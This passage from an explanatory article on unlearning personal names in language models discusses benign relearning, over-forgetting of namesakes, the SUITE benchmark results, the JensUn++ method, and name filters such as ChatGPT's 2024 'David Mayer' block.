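*Rethinking Benign Relearning* addresses a different weakness, that a little further training on harmless text can restore forgotten facts. In its main experiment, Llama 2 unlearned ten TOFU authors. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. The researchers then trained the unlearned model on one of two harmless sets: other questions about the same authors that included their names, or questions asking for the full names of different authors.

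The questions about different authors restored the forgotten names more reliably, although they never mentioned those names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on the same authors restored nothing, while training on the full-name questions about other people restored names after a few updates. Unlearning had apparently suppressed the question-and-answer format more than the link to a particular person.

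The proposed remedy, syntactic diversification, is to paraphrase the forget questions into many sentence structures before unlearning. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, this makes relearning harder, speeds up forgetting and eases the trade-off between forgetting and keeping the model's other abilities. However, the paraphrases can all spell the name the same way.

Varying only the sentences in a forget set could even make the forgetting cover fewer name variants. If a hundred differently built sentences all contain "Warren Buffett", that exact name is the most reliable thing they have in common. The model might then tie the forgetting more closely to that name and apply it less to "Warren Edward Buffett". Nobody has tested this, but it's a good reason to vary the name along with the sentences.

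The scoring in the same experiment could also miss name variants in answers. An answer counted as recovery only if it contained the author's exact full name, so a model that left out the middle name of "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" would have passed as having forgotten him.

In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used NPO and RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr, after damaging the forget texts in one of three ways. They masked random tokens, had a language model rewrite the texts, or had it rewrite them with a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text as machine-generated. Forgetting worked about as well as with clean texts until they masked more than about 30% of the tokens. They conclude that unlearning depends more on a text's meaning than on its exact wording.

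The experiment shows that training on altered text can cover questions in normal wording. With names, the developer usually trains on the normal form and wants to cover altered ones, which the experiment didn't test.

Hazardous material also conveys its subject through many words, so losing some of them matters little. A name is much easier to damage. Masking 30% of tokens at random leaves a four-token name intact only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). None of the three kinds of damage targeted names, and it's unclear whether unlearning a person would still work with as much masking.

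### People who share a name, or nearly do

Covering more spellings increases the risk of over-forgetting. "John Stewart" is a natural misspelling of the comedian Jon Stewart, but also the correct name of a folk singer who belonged to the Kingston Trio. If a developer adds that spelling to the comedian's forget set, the model may forget the singer as well.

A stronger edit can't separate a person's nickname from a stranger's similar name if it affects both equally. Suppose each name receives 0.4 of the edit, and the facts behind them start with equal leads. Any edit strong enough to cover the nickname will also erase the stranger's facts. Separating the two requires examples of the nickname in the forget set and of the stranger in the retain set.

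Telling two people apart is harder still when they have exactly the same name, like Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the well-known computer scientist. The vector at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so in "When was Michael Jordan, the computer scientist, born?" the vector at "Jordan" is the same as in the matching question about the player. ROME would make the same change at that position for both men. In "When was the computer scientist Michael Jordan born?" the profession comes first and can change the vector. A test for over-forgetting should therefore try both word orders.

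Peleg and colleagues built a dataset, SUITE, that tests something similar with events. For the Challenger disaster, its "lexical" questions are harmless ones like those in the capitalization test. One is about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known part of the ocean. Other questions cover facts about the shuttle other than its loss, such as the year of its first flight.

The table covers the same unlearned models as the capitalization test. Their training data was narrower than SUITE's, with retain questions on related topics such as other space missions. The scores are percentages of correct answers to 50 lexical questions and 25 about the shuttle:

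| Method | Same words, unrelated sense | The shuttle, apart from the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70 | 44 |
| GradDiff | 42 | 0 |
| NPO | 58 | 16 |
| RMU | 56 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 70 | 0 |

JensUn++ removed all of the model's knowledge about the shuttle but none of its knowledge about the unrelated senses. A similar result for a person's name would mean that the model keeps facts about a distant namesake but loses permitted facts about the target.

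With SUITE's own training data, which includes retain questions about the shuttle, JensUn++ answered 36% of the shuttle questions correctly instead of none. Its lexical score fell by only four questions, to 62%. GradDiff's score across all the retain questions rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% before unlearning.

JensUn++ scored 68% on the lexical test when trained without the lexical questions and 62% when trained with them. Peleg and colleagues call these questions essential for a precise boundary, but this result doesn't support that. They suggest that other retain questions, such as those about the shuttle, already contain the same words. A precise boundary seems to depend on the name appearing somewhere in the retain set, in a context the model should remember.

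### How JensUn++ draws the boundary

JensUn++ trains the model to answer forget questions with a fluent refusal, while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model. In half of the training examples, the refusal begins only after part of the old answer, so the model learns to stop even if it has started to reveal a fact. Without this step, the model still revealed 48% of the facts about the disaster under some wording of the question, compared with none when the step was included.

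The method also pairs each forget question with a retain question of the same form. A question about how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart might be paired with one about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. The form alone then doesn't show which question the model should refuse. Pairing also improved forgetting with other methods. With GradDiff, it cut the share of facts the model still revealed from 40% to 4%.

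Two of SUITE's topics concern people: Steve Jobs's illness and the legal guardianship of Britney Spears. After JensUn++ had removed all four topics in turn, the model still answered 13 of 25 other questions about Jobs correctly, the same number as before. For Spears, it answered eight correctly, down from nine. After GradDiff, it answered only seven correctly for Jobs and four for Spears. So a model can forget some facts about a person and keep others under the same name, at least when the retain set distinguishes between them.

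These results provide less evidence about name variants, because neither the training nor the tests systematically misspelled the names or replaced them with aliases. The training used 15 rewordings of each forget question. The tests added role-play and questions in French and Spanish, which raised the share of facts revealed by at most two percentage points. SUITE also has no test for people whose names are one letter away from the target's. Such a test would be easy to build by asking about those people before and after unlearning.

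### Blocking a name outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate program search its output for a name. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". A handful of other names also triggered the error, including the name of an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements about him. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Within days, ChatGPT could write that name again, but some of the others were still blocked.

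The abrupt error suggests a filter on the output rather than a change to the model's knowledge. A filter that matches only the letters of "David Mayer" cannot tell whether a sentence is about the theatre historian of that name or the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild.

A string filter works on the finished text, so it doesn't matter how a name is split into tokens. Adding a nickname or removing a mistaken entry takes seconds, and the filter leaves the model's other knowledge intact.

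Exact matching misses any spelling that isn't on the filter's list. A filter that checks only the output for names also lets through facts that don't include the name, such as "He was born in 1930." The facts stay in the weights, and anyone who can download the model can run it without the filter. The list can also become a privacy problem, since users can find out which names are on it by watching for errors, as they did in 2024.

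Approximate matching catches more misspellings but also matches unrelated words. A filter for "Buffett" that allows a one-letter difference will also match "buffet" if it ignores capitals, so it will block questions about buffet meals. Requiring the first name as well would avoid this, but questions that use only the surname would then get through. Short names are more prone to false matches, because "King" is one letter away from "Kong", "Ring" and "Ming".

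### Correcting the name before the model reads it

A program can rewrite a question instead of blocking it. It could restore capitals and accents, correct "Waren Buffett" to "Warren Buffett", and then tokenize the result in the usual way, so that the unlearned model receives the standard spelling of the name.

Baser and colleagues note that the operator of a hosted service can enforce the normal tokenization. This almost completely solves the problem of alternative tokenizations on that service, but the protection disappears once a developer releases the weights.

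Misspellings are harder, because the program has to infer which person the user means. If it favors famous names, it will change a correctly spelled "John Stewart" to "Jon Stewart", and the model will then refuse or describe the wrong man. A user who asks whether "Waren" is a typo may also not get a useful answer if the program corrects the spelling before the question reaches the model.

Spelling correction can't connect "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" with Stevie Wonder. Connecting them takes a table of aliases. Wikipedia's redirects could partly supply one for famous people, but not for most private individuals. Names in other scripts need a table too, since automatic conversion rarely restores the customary Latin spelling.

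Normalization also depends entirely on how well the model has forgotten the canonical name. If unlearning under "Michael Jordan" was weak and the model would not have recognised "Michael Joordan", correcting the spelling will cause the model to reveal the facts.
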